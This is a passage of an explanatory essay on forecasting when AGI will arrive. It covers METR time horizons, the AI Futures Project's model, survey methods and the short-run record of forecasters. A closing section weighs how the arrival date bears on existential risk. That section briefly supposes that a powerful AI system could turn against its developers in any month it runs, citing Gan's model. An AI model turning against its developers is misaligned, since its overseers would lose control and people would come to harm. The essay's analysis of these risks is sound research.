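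The date also depends on how reliable AI must be. An extrapolation starting in May 2026 from the Mythos preview's horizon of about three hours at 80% reliability has AI reaching 160 hours at the same reliability around the end of March 2028 at the faster rate, or in September 2029 at the slower one. Many jobs would require more than 80% reliability.

The starting point is becoming hard to measure. METR warned in May 2026 that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and the calculation above starts at that limit. For more capable systems, a forecaster has to guess the starting point as well as the trend.

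Horizons also differ enormously between kinds of task. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers software engineering (SWE) tasks that are easy to check and need little invention. The author expected AI to have a 50% horizon of years to decades on these tasks by the end of 2026, but a 90% horizon closer to hours or days. A forecaster could conclude that AI could already replace most programmers or that it was nowhere near doing so, depending on whether they extrapolated from the 50% or the 90% horizon.

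Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that METR's measurements overstate what AI can do in real work, because a benchmark needs tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he finds that AI completes much shorter tasks there than METR's measurements suggest. He also says that from June to October 2026, the length of tasks OpenAI's systems completed with 80% success grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. If he is right, forecasts based on the chart need a lower growth rate as well as a lower starting point. His evidence covers little of what happens at Anthropic, which has not released comparable data.

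Extrapolators have also underestimated AI progress. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in mid-January. Ten months before they were due to resolve, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already looked much too conservative.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's model combines these approaches. It projects "effective compute", which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms, and accounts for AI speeding up research. Each author enters their own distribution for each parameter, and the model runs many simulations. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's programmers. The model then simulates progress up to AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

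Dating the Automated Coder requires an estimate of how much effective compute it needs. The forecasters first based this estimate on METR's time horizon, asking how long a horizon an Automated Coder would have. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimates of the horizon's current doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo had also cut the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

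That last change is a judgement about a requirement nobody can measure. On a plain exponential trend, dividing the target by three removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at Kokotajlo's new rate. The full model isn't a plain exponential, so this is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that a good part of his revision came from changing his mind about the target.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were less happy with the time horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder. It adds two other ways to set the requirement and gives the most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. A simplified version needs only three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's medians were a current uplift of 2, five months for the uplift minus 1 to double, and an uplift of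 20 for an Automated Coder.

The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. Each of the other rows in this table changes one number, using figures discussed in the paper.

| Assumption | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | May 2028 |
| Current uplift is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | September 2027 |
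| Current uplift is 1.04, the low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| An Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

The estimated date depends much less on the future requirement than on the current uplift. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the date by less than four months, while varying the current uplift across plausible values moves it by more than two and a half years. The current uplift is hard to measure because programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Sarma and colleagues describe an earlier METR experiment in which experienced programmers were 19% slower with AI tools but thought they had been 20% faster. That experiment used tools from early 2025. METR thinks its later study underestimated the speedup, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

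The doubling time has similar problems. In Anthropic's surveys, the uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies that the uplift minus 1 was doubling every two months. But the first figure is a median among heavy users of the company's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean, so the two are not strictly comparable. Correcting for an unusually strong model at the end of the period lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly because other researchers he respects thought that growth was slower. The AI Futures Project reasonably argues that if employees always exaggerate the uplift by the same proportion, their answers will give the wrong starting point but roughly the right rate of growth.

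The third method uses an estimate of how the leading AI company's revenue rises with the capability of its models, and a guess at how much revenue the company would have when it first had an Automated Coder. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Revenue is easier to observe than uplift, but it also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much computing power a company reserves for customers.

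All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because the same people chose the parameters for every method, and they acknowledge that they may have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simplified uplift model before he set his own uplift parameters.

Lifland and Brendan Halstead also adjust the model's output before settling on their forecasts. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes, because the group's previous model gave December 2028 for a similar milestone and he now thinks his own forecast of 2030 looks closer to the truth. Halstead's parameters gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was overconfident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%.

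These forecasts also assume that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. A risk estimate that uses them has to account for the chance of one. If someone accepts Halstead's 60% but sees a 30% chance that governments or companies will delay the Automated Coder beyond January 2030, her probability that it arrives by then is 70% × 60%, or 42%.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their dates again on 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that this puts the acceleration five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all think that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, unless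 there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, and means an AI that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Much of this revision depends on a single estimate with a wide range. Work that would take two years at the old pace takes about 18 months at 1.3 times that pace, a year at twice the pace and eight months at three times. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that the case for acceleration is much stronger when the data include Anthropic's unreleased models, and that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress down. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops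 better AI.) In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. The authors published quickly because they thought the matter urgent. They say the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would overturn the main conclusions.

### Counting the years without success

The models described so far all need detailed assumptions about AI. Davidson's earlier work on "semi-informative priors" deliberately makes very few. It treats each year of AI research as a trial that might produce AGI, and estimates the next trial's chance of success from the long run of failures so far.

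The method starts with the probability that the first trial succeeds, written as 1/N. After n failures, the probability that the next trial succeeds is:

1 / (N + n)

If the chance in the first year is 1 in 300, then after 70 failures the chance in the next year is 1 in 370. Each failure lowers the probability a little, because it is weak evidence that the problem is hard. The probability of at least one success in the next m trials is:

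m / (N + n + m − 1)

Suppose the trials began in 1957, the year after the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name, so that there have been 70 failures by the end of 2026. If the first-year chance was 1 in 300, the probability that AGI arrives in the 14 years from 2027 to 2040 is 14/383, or 3.7%. The probability is 7.7% if the first-year chance was 1 in 100, and 1.3% if it was 1 in 1,000.

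The answer depends heavily on N, which the 70 failures don't determine, so Davidson used other ambitious research goals as a guide. The answer also depends on what counts as a trial. If each fixed percentage increase in research effort or computing power is a trial, instead of each year, there will be many more trials when investment is growing fast, and the probability will usually be higher.

The method's weakness is that it gives the same result whether AI stagnated over the last decade or advanced enough to write most of its developers' code. It was a useful check on enthusiasm when there was little direct evidence about how close AGI was. Much more evidence is now available, and a forecaster who still gives AGI a 3.7% chance by 2040 has to explain why she ignores it. The rule also makes success certain if the trials go on forever, so anyone who thinks AGI may be impossible has to add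 a separate probability that it never arrives.

### Uncertain numbers and uncertain models

A forecaster can be unsure about the numbers that go into a model or about its form. With most models, forecasters handle the first problem by drawing each number from a distribution and running the calculation many times. The spread of the results shows how much the uncertain numbers matter, but only if the form of the model is right.

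The target of 1,600 hours was 6.6 doublings away in May 2026. If every doubling takes four months, AI reaches it in 27 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about 20 months, and if each takes 10% longer, about 35 months. The arrival date therefore ranges from January 2028 to April 2029. Yet the three curves are less than a month apart after the first two doublings, and METR's measurements are too noisy to distinguish them that early.

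The gap widens further out. If each doubling keeps taking 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029. No AI will do infinitely long tasks, but a forecaster might read this date as the point where AI can do any task that a person can. The other two curves have no such date. Giving the doubling time a wider distribution would not reveal this possibility, because it comes from the shape of the curve.

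People who accept the same trend can reach very different dates. In a comment on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a reader extrapolated from a 125-day doubling time and projected a one-month horizon at 80% reliability in February 2029. That was only about six months earlier than an older extrapolation, so the reader asked why another forecaster had moved his median for full automation by two years. The reply was that the forecaster now expected more acceleration from AI and expected the trend to start bending upwards sooner.

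A forecaster who is unsure of the form can weight several forms and average them, as Cotra did with her anchors and the AI Futures Project does with its three methods. David Roodman's main criticism of Cotra's draft, quoted in *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, concerned this "ecumenical" approach. How to combine two answers depends on how they are related. Suppose one anchor suggests 10³² operations and another 10³⁶, with equal confidence. If they are noisy measurements of the same quantity, the best estimate is near 10³⁴, and having both should make a forecaster more certain. If they are rival theories, one is probably wrong, and 10³⁴ may be unlikely under either. Cotra's anchors look more like rival theories, so averaging their distributions seems defensible, but the weights are her judgement.

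Sarma and colleagues call the sensitivity of compute models to their parameters "extreme" and say that modest changes in estimates of biological efficiency can shift the anchors' dates by decades. With Cotra's own growth rates, those estimates would have to change by many orders of magnitude to move the dates that far, unless spending and prices had already levelled off. But estimates of the brain's computation do differ by orders of magnitude, so the criticism holds. One forecaster recalled replacing each value in Cotra's spreadsheet with the one he thought right and getting a median of about 2030 instead of 2050.

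The review also finds that nobody has systematically replicated Cotra's or Davidson's model, or tried hard to find flaws in either. In most fields where a forecast matters this much, several teams would have rebuilt the model, looked for coding errors and tested other assumptions. Such checks can change forecasts. In July 2025, for example, corrections to the model behind *AI 2027* helped move Lifland's median for AGI from 2031 to 2033.

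Critics say these models give false precision. Dozens of parameters and a smooth curve make a forecast look like a measurement, but its date may depend mostly on two or three guesses, and people who started with different guesses will have no reason to change their minds. In *AI Timelines*, a discussion from when Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI, he compared his median date for AI being able to do 99% of fully remote jobs with Cotra's and Erdil's. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

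The modellers agree with much of this. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky says he accepts most of the specific criticisms he has heard of Cotra's method, and thinks she mostly does too. He finds the method useful for ruling out extreme dates. Writing down the assumptions behind a forecast also lets other people see which one they reject, which they cannot do with a bare guess of 2040.

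Bounds can be wrong too. The 10th percentile of Cotra's 2020 distribution was 2031, so if transformative AI arrives before then, it will fall outside her 80% interval. Such an early arrival would count against using the model even as a bound, though it would not prove the model wrong, since its probability under the model was 10%.

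## Dating the arrival with surveys, panels and forecasting platforms

A model gives a date only after somebody has chosen its parameters. Researchers can instead ask people for the date directly, as they have done since the early 1970s. Few people have a whole probability distribution in mind, so researchers ask for a few points and fill in the rest of the distribution themselves.

### Turning answers into a distribution

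*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 round of AI Impacts' survey. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half were given fixed numbers of years and estimated the chance of reaching the milestone within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

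The fitted curve can differ from the respondent's answers. A gamma distribution has two adjustable parameters, so it can pass exactly through two points but usually not three. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance of reaching a milestone within 150 years. The fitted curve puts that chance at 99.98%, which cuts the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. But when he switched to flexible curves that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast hardly changed, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable.

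A gamma curve also always reaches 100% eventually, so it can't represent a chance that AI of this kind never arrives. Boris gives highly capable AI only a 50% chance of ever arriving, but the curve would give him some very late dates instead. LEAP avoids this by asking whether AGI will arrive and, if so, when.

The method of pooling matters more than the shape of the curve. Suppose three people put the chance of arrival by 2040 at 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean is 35% and the median is 10%. Grace and colleagues used the mean, while Adamczewski used the median but had very little confidence that this was an improvement. In his comparisons, the median gave later dates than the mean for low probabilities of arrival and earlier dates for high ones, so the pooled forecast looked more certain. The mean therefore lends more support to worries about a very early arrival, because it gives weight to a minority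 who expect one.

Averaging the dates themselves works badly. In the 2023 survey, some respondents were asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely. The median answer was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few people gave enormous numbers.

### Current forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute put its AGI question to the LEAP panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the panel had 339 experts at its launch and that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys.

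Assuming AGI arrives, the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert dated it to 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. After allowing for the 20% chance of no AGI before 2100, these dates imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Someone with these views would give AGI an even chance of arriving by the late 2050s, several years later than the 2050 date.

The question was when most panellists would *agree* that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises treating answers about what panellists will say as plain probabilities. An expert who is sure that AGI is coming, but expects her colleagues to argue for a decade about whether it has arrived, should give a later date than the one she expects for AGI itself.

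AI Impacts did not publish its late 2024 survey until September 2026. Portfolio reports that the researchers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. On Metaculus, anyone can enter a forecast and change it later. On 26 July 2026, its question list showed dates for weakly general AI and for a more demanding "first general AI system". Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October.

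| Who answered, and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, April to May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters, April to May 2026 | AGI as LEAP defines it | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | High-level machine intelligence | 50% by 2042 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be automated | 50% by 2098 |
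| About 1,800 Metaculus users, July 2026 | Weakly general AI | Median August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus users, July 2026 | First general AI system | Median October 2032 |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | AI that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks | 22% say it exists; another 44% expect it within five years |

Harder milestones do not always get later dates. AI Impacts' respondents dated high-level machine intelligence eight years earlier than LEAP's experts dated AGI, even though high-level machine intelligence is harder to reach than LEAP's AGI and the respondents answered before the progress of 2025 and 2026. LEAP's requirements that AGI be for sale and that most of the panel recognise it may explain part of the gap. The presence of economists on LEAP's panel probably doesn't explain it, because Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences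 between types of expert in the first three surveys.

The people who answer may also differ from those who don't. Only about one in ten of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio notes that staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that she thinks misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. She and her colleagues found in 2023 that most of the groups of researchers they could identify replied at similar rates, but people with strong views about the arrival date might still have been keener to reply.

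Metaculus has a different selection problem. The Effective Altruism Forum post describes Metaculus users as optimistic about AI capabilities and says many come from communities where belief in near-term AGI is strong. The Cybernews poll is too small to be strong evidence, and its definition was much easier to meet than LEAP's.

The best-known early survey also had selection problems. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 549 people in four groups and received 170 replies. For their easier version of high-level machine intelligence, the median answers were a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. But 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI and its risks. That group's median year for a 50% chance was 2040, while the medians in the other three groups were between 2048 and 2050.

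Müller and Bostrom let people answer "never" but left those answers out of the medians. On the 90% question, 28 people answered "never". Counting those answers as later than every date given would have moved the median to about the 60th percentile of the dates, which is later than the reported median of 2075.

They also remarked that predictions of AI tend to cluster around 25 years away, no matter when someone asks. AI Impacts' surveys no longer fit that pattern. In 2016, researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away. By late 2024, they put it 18 years away, so the expected wait had shrunk by 27 years in only eight.

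### How wording moves the date

In every round of AI Impacts' survey, researchers have predicted that every occupation would be automated decades after every task, measured by the year in which their pooled forecast for each reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
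| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Occupations are made up of tasks, so if machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, or very nearly every one. Grace and colleagues describe two differences in how the questions were asked. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after others about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and after people had been asked to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about a job that is hard to automate may well have made them more cautious.

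Researchers' answers also conflict when they are asked about a single profession. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that researchers in 2023 gave machines a 25% chance of doing every task by the early 2030s, but gave AI only a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033.

Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for years or probabilities. In 2023, people who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years put the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference almost certainly comes from the format. The published date of 2047 combines both versions and so doesn't show the gap between 2040 and 2057.

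Adamczewski thinks the questions about tasks and occupations should also be combined. When he combined the 2023 answers and used the median, he got a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. He worries that reporting the results separately lets people pick whichever date they prefer. Of seven academic papers he found that quoted either date, six gave only the earlier one. His combined figure is harder to quote selectively, but it averages two conflicting answers and may not describe what anyone believes.

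Whether the forecast is about tasks or occupations changes the risk estimate. In the 2023 results, the chance of machines doing every task by about 2050 was just over 50%, compared with just under 20% for every occupation. If the conditional risk is 10%, arrivals by 2050 contribute about 5 percentage points of risk using the task forecast and 2 using the occupation forecast.

Experienced forecasters also gave very different answers depending on the milestone. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts debated and revised their forecasts until the end of October 2022. The superforecasters' median date for "advanced AI" was 2060, according to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-style programming problems and learn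 *Montezuma's Revenge*.

In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters gave only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. They gave a 3.8% chance of "transformative AI" by the same year, defined as world output rising more than 15% above its previous annual record. These answers may be consistent, because the milestones differ and more people answered the later survey. But a news report about "when superforecasters expect AGI" could have cited any of them.

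### Uncertainty and disagreement

A wide pooled forecast can come from people who are each unsure, or from people who are each confident but disagree. Its variance, the average squared distance from the mean, is the sum of these two parts:

total variance = average variance within forecasters + variance between forecasters' means

Suppose one forecaster's distribution is centred on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The variance within forecasters is 10², or 100. Each centre is 10 years from the overall mean of 2050, so the variance between them is also 100. The total is 200, which gives the pooled forecast a standard deviation of about 14 years. If the two came to agree on 2050 but grew no more certain, the pooled standard deviation would fall to 10 years, a drop of less than a third.

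Murphy and colleagues asked LEAP's panel of experts for their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles, built a distribution from each person's answers and pooled the results. Across all the questions that let people express uncertainty, 49% of the variation came from each forecaster's own uncertainty and 51% from differences between forecasters. Those questions covered topics such as electricity use, benchmark scores and AI assistance at work. LEAP later asked when AGI would arrive, and the split for that question could be quite different.

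LEAP's quartiles for AGI, 2039 and 2065, are typical answers from individual experts, so the 26 years between them mostly reflect how unsure one expert is and leave out most of the disagreement among experts. If the AGI question also had an even split between individual uncertainty and disagreement, the pooled distribution would be about 1.4 times as wide, with some 37 years between its quartiles.

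AI Impacts' charts can mislead in a similar way. They have shown a 95% confidence interval for the average forecast, which is narrow with thousands of respondents even if their forecasts differ widely. Adamczewski instead shows the range covering the middle half of individual forecasts. In his combined version, the range for 2048 runs from a 1% to a 60% chance of full automation.

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from the wording, since two people with identical views could have answered differently because they received different questions. Adamczewski accepts that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided. Even so, on the question about occupations, answers for 2080 and 2100 clustered near 0% and near 100%. The average for those years falls between the clusters and is close to few people's views.

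### The short-run record

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but many of the people who made one have also made forecasts for dates that have already passed. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament gave low probabilities to several benchmark results that AI had reached by 2025. LEAP's panellists have since repeatedly underestimated AI progress in the same way.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, covering a survey from November and December 2025, found that benchmark results had outpaced most panellists' near-term expectations. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, one of the panellists, compares his own and others' forecasts with what happened.

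| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median LEAP expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | 14% in 2026 (median LEAP expert) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (median LEAP expert) | 3.1 hours in May 2026 |
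| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an unsolved problem of the Millennium Prize kind | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | Claimed in September 2026, not yet fully checked |

The time horizon forecast went out of date almost immediately. When the survey opened, the horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to slightly more than double by December. Before the survey closed, METR added a model that had already doubled it.

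The same experts expected AI to reach eight-hour tasks at 80% reliability by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. AI would get there in September 2027 at seven months per doubling, the slower of the two rates in the previous section, and in February 2027 at four months per doubling. Either the experts expected the trend to slow sharply or they didn't use it. Superforecasters said 2028, still later than either rate implies.

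Todd found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated recent progress most, while AI experts were somewhat closer. AI company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He thinks it would have been reasonable to assume that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months. His own forecasts were too low partly because AI progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether it would stay fast. He therefore often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

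If most of the five misses in the table come from the same surprise, they are closer to one large mistake than to five independent ones, and they count less against the forecasters. Not every forecast has been too slow. Todd says that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now. Between 2016 and AI Impacts' next two surveys, researchers moved 15 of 18 predictions for specific tasks later and three earlier.

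Some of the fastest forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that *AI 2027* assessed its own scenario in February 2026 and found progress running at about two-thirds of the expected pace. Todd, writing in October, estimates 70 to 90% of that pace. But the scenario underestimated revenue. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $65 billion.

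### Revisions in both directions

Many well-known forecasters have changed their dates more than once. In 2023 and 2024, as ChatGPT and its successors improved, most who published new forecasts moved their dates earlier. In 2025 several moved theirs later, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, while Todd moved his earlier.

After its February assessment, the *AI 2027* team put the likely arrival of AGI between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer. By April, Kokotajlo and Lifland had started moving their dates earlier again, and in November Lifland and colleagues returned to a forecast of 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. Among a group of prominent forecasters with a record of public predictions, everyone who changed their date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

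A good forecaster can move her median date earlier one month and later the next. If she expects to move it earlier next month, she already has a reason to do so now, so her future revisions should be about as likely to go in either direction, allowing for their size. A long series of revisions in the same direction is more suspicious, because it suggests she is reacting too slowly to the evidence. The date for high-level machine intelligence in AI Impacts' surveys has moved earlier in every round since 2016, but different people answered each time, so some of the change could come from who replied.

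A forecaster's date can also move later just because time has passed. Someone who always gives AGI a 7% chance of arriving in the next year will always have a median about ten years away, so her date moves a year later each year without any error on her part.

Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 2028 on 31 October 2022, after moving about six years closer that year, and it was still 2028 in July 2026. Nearly four years without an arrival would by themselves have pushed the median later, so forecasters must have seen enough progress to offset them. Over the same period, Metaculus's date for its more demanding system moved from 2040 to 2032.

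LEAP better shows how much individuals have changed their views, because the same 264 experts and superforecasters answered one question in both 2025 and 2026. They rated AI's expected impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's "Technological Richter Scale", where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The experts' mean rating rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Although AI progress had exceeded many of their short-run forecasts, 74% of participants stayed within one point of their earlier answer.

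### From short-run misses to long-run dates

A forecaster who underestimated how soon AI would master benchmarks has to decide what that mistake means for her AGI forecast. Suppose that in 2025 she expected AI to master a set of mathematics problems in five years and reach AGI in 25 years, but AI mastered the problems in one year.

The missed forecast alone doesn't show how she should correct her 2050 date for AGI. If she failed to foresee a single breakthrough, and thinks the remaining work will take as long as she expected, AGI comes four years sooner, in 2046. If all AI research is going five times as fast as she thought, the remaining 25 years become five, and AGI comes in 2030. If mathematics turned out to need less general ability than she had assumed, she might leave her date unchanged.

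People who disagree about when AGI will arrive also don't seem to differ much in short-run accuracy. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 with those who expected it later. The later group predicted 2025 slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. If people who expect AGI in five years and people who expect it in 50 make similar predictions for next year, next year's results will tell us little about which group is right.

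They disagree more about whether high scores lead to AI that can replace whole professions. Epoch AI cautions that large gains on benchmarks may or may not have broader effects on society. A forecaster who expects a late arrival can point out that GDP and employment have so far changed about as little as she predicted. One who expects an early arrival can reply that AI could do most AI research before economic statistics changed much, so the lack of change so far is weak evidence against an early date. It would be more useful to test whether AI can run long research projects without people stepping in to fix them, because the two forecasters would expect different results well before 2050.

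Anyone who based an AGI date on a rate of progress that proved too low should still move the date earlier, unless they have a separate reason to expect a slowdown. Superforecasters appear to have done something like this. In 2022 their median for the tournament's "advanced AI" was 2060, 14 years later than the experts'. By spring 2026 their median for LEAP's AGI, if it arrives before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. The questions and panels differ, so the size of the change is uncertain, but superforecasters as a group no longer give later dates than the experts.

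## Why an earlier arrival might be more or less dangerous

A forecaster with a distribution over arrival dates still needs to estimate the risk conditional on each date. Lifland gave earlier arrivals a higher risk, mainly because later ones leave more time for work on alignment. But time also changes how much computing power is available, who is building AI, and what else might have gone wrong by then. Some of these changes would make a late arrival more dangerous.

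### State risks and step risks

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk comes from being in a vulnerable condition, and it grows for as long as the condition lasts. An asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2060 than by 2030 because there are more years in which it could. A step risk comes from making a transition, and humanity faces it once, no matter how long it waits beforehand.

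Stephen McAleese's *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) treats superintelligence, AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field, as a step risk, meaning that the danger comes from the transition itself. If the transition goes wrong, catastrophe probably follows soon. If it goes well, the AI is powerful enough to remove most other threats, so total risk stops rising. Delay therefore exposes humanity for longer to state risks, which accumulate over time, but it may make the step safer, though only if something useful happens in the meantime.

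AI can also be a state risk. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models the period between the Automated Coder and AI that beats top human experts at virtually everything. A powerful system could turn against its developers in any month they run it, which is a state hazard. Training a stronger system, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step hazard. Spreading the same progress over twice as many months doubles the state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged, unless people learn something that makes the systems safer.

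### Time to prepare

The most common argument for a later arrival is that it gives safety researchers more time. The strongest objection is that some years are much more useful for research than others. McAleese notes that as the first superintelligence gets closer, researchers become surer that they are studying the techniques it will use. An extra decade long before that point might produce little that anyone can apply. Lifland adds that longer timelines could even mean less time with strong systems. This would happen if AI arrived late and then improved suddenly, leaving researchers fewer months with anything resembling the dangerous system.

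In Gan's scenario, the benefit of a pause depends heavily on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, and a 12-month pause at the start, with safety work continuing, cuts it to 40%. Gan based both figures on the AI Futures Project's judgements and calculated that, to produce this reduction, each month of safety research would have to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. If the research were half as productive, the risk after the same pause would be about 57% by his formula. If it achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk slightly, because the existing system would run for another year.

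More time could also let governments pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties, but institutions could get worse instead. Lifland was unsure whether longer timelines would help with coordination, because the leading developers at a later date might not care about alignment at all. McAleese worries that a war between great powers, or tension over resources as the climate changes, could end cooperation and set off a technological race. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that badly designed rules could absorb effort without reducing the real dangers. There seems to be no general reason to expect better institutions in 2045 than in 2030. The argument for a few more years is therefore stronger when it rests on a specific development, such as a treaty under negotiation, than when it assumes that governments will catch up.

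Lifland leaned slightly towards the view that delay helps coordination, because a later arrival probably comes with more "warning shots", incidents that alarm people without causing a catastrophe. But the number of incidents depends on how long people use fairly capable systems, and a later arrival doesn't necessarily lengthen that period. People may also respond badly. A frightened government could ban AI at home and leave its development to less careful countries. Bostrom also expects the public to take the next warning less seriously if calls for a pause are ignored and no disaster follows.

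### Spare hardware, speed and the developers

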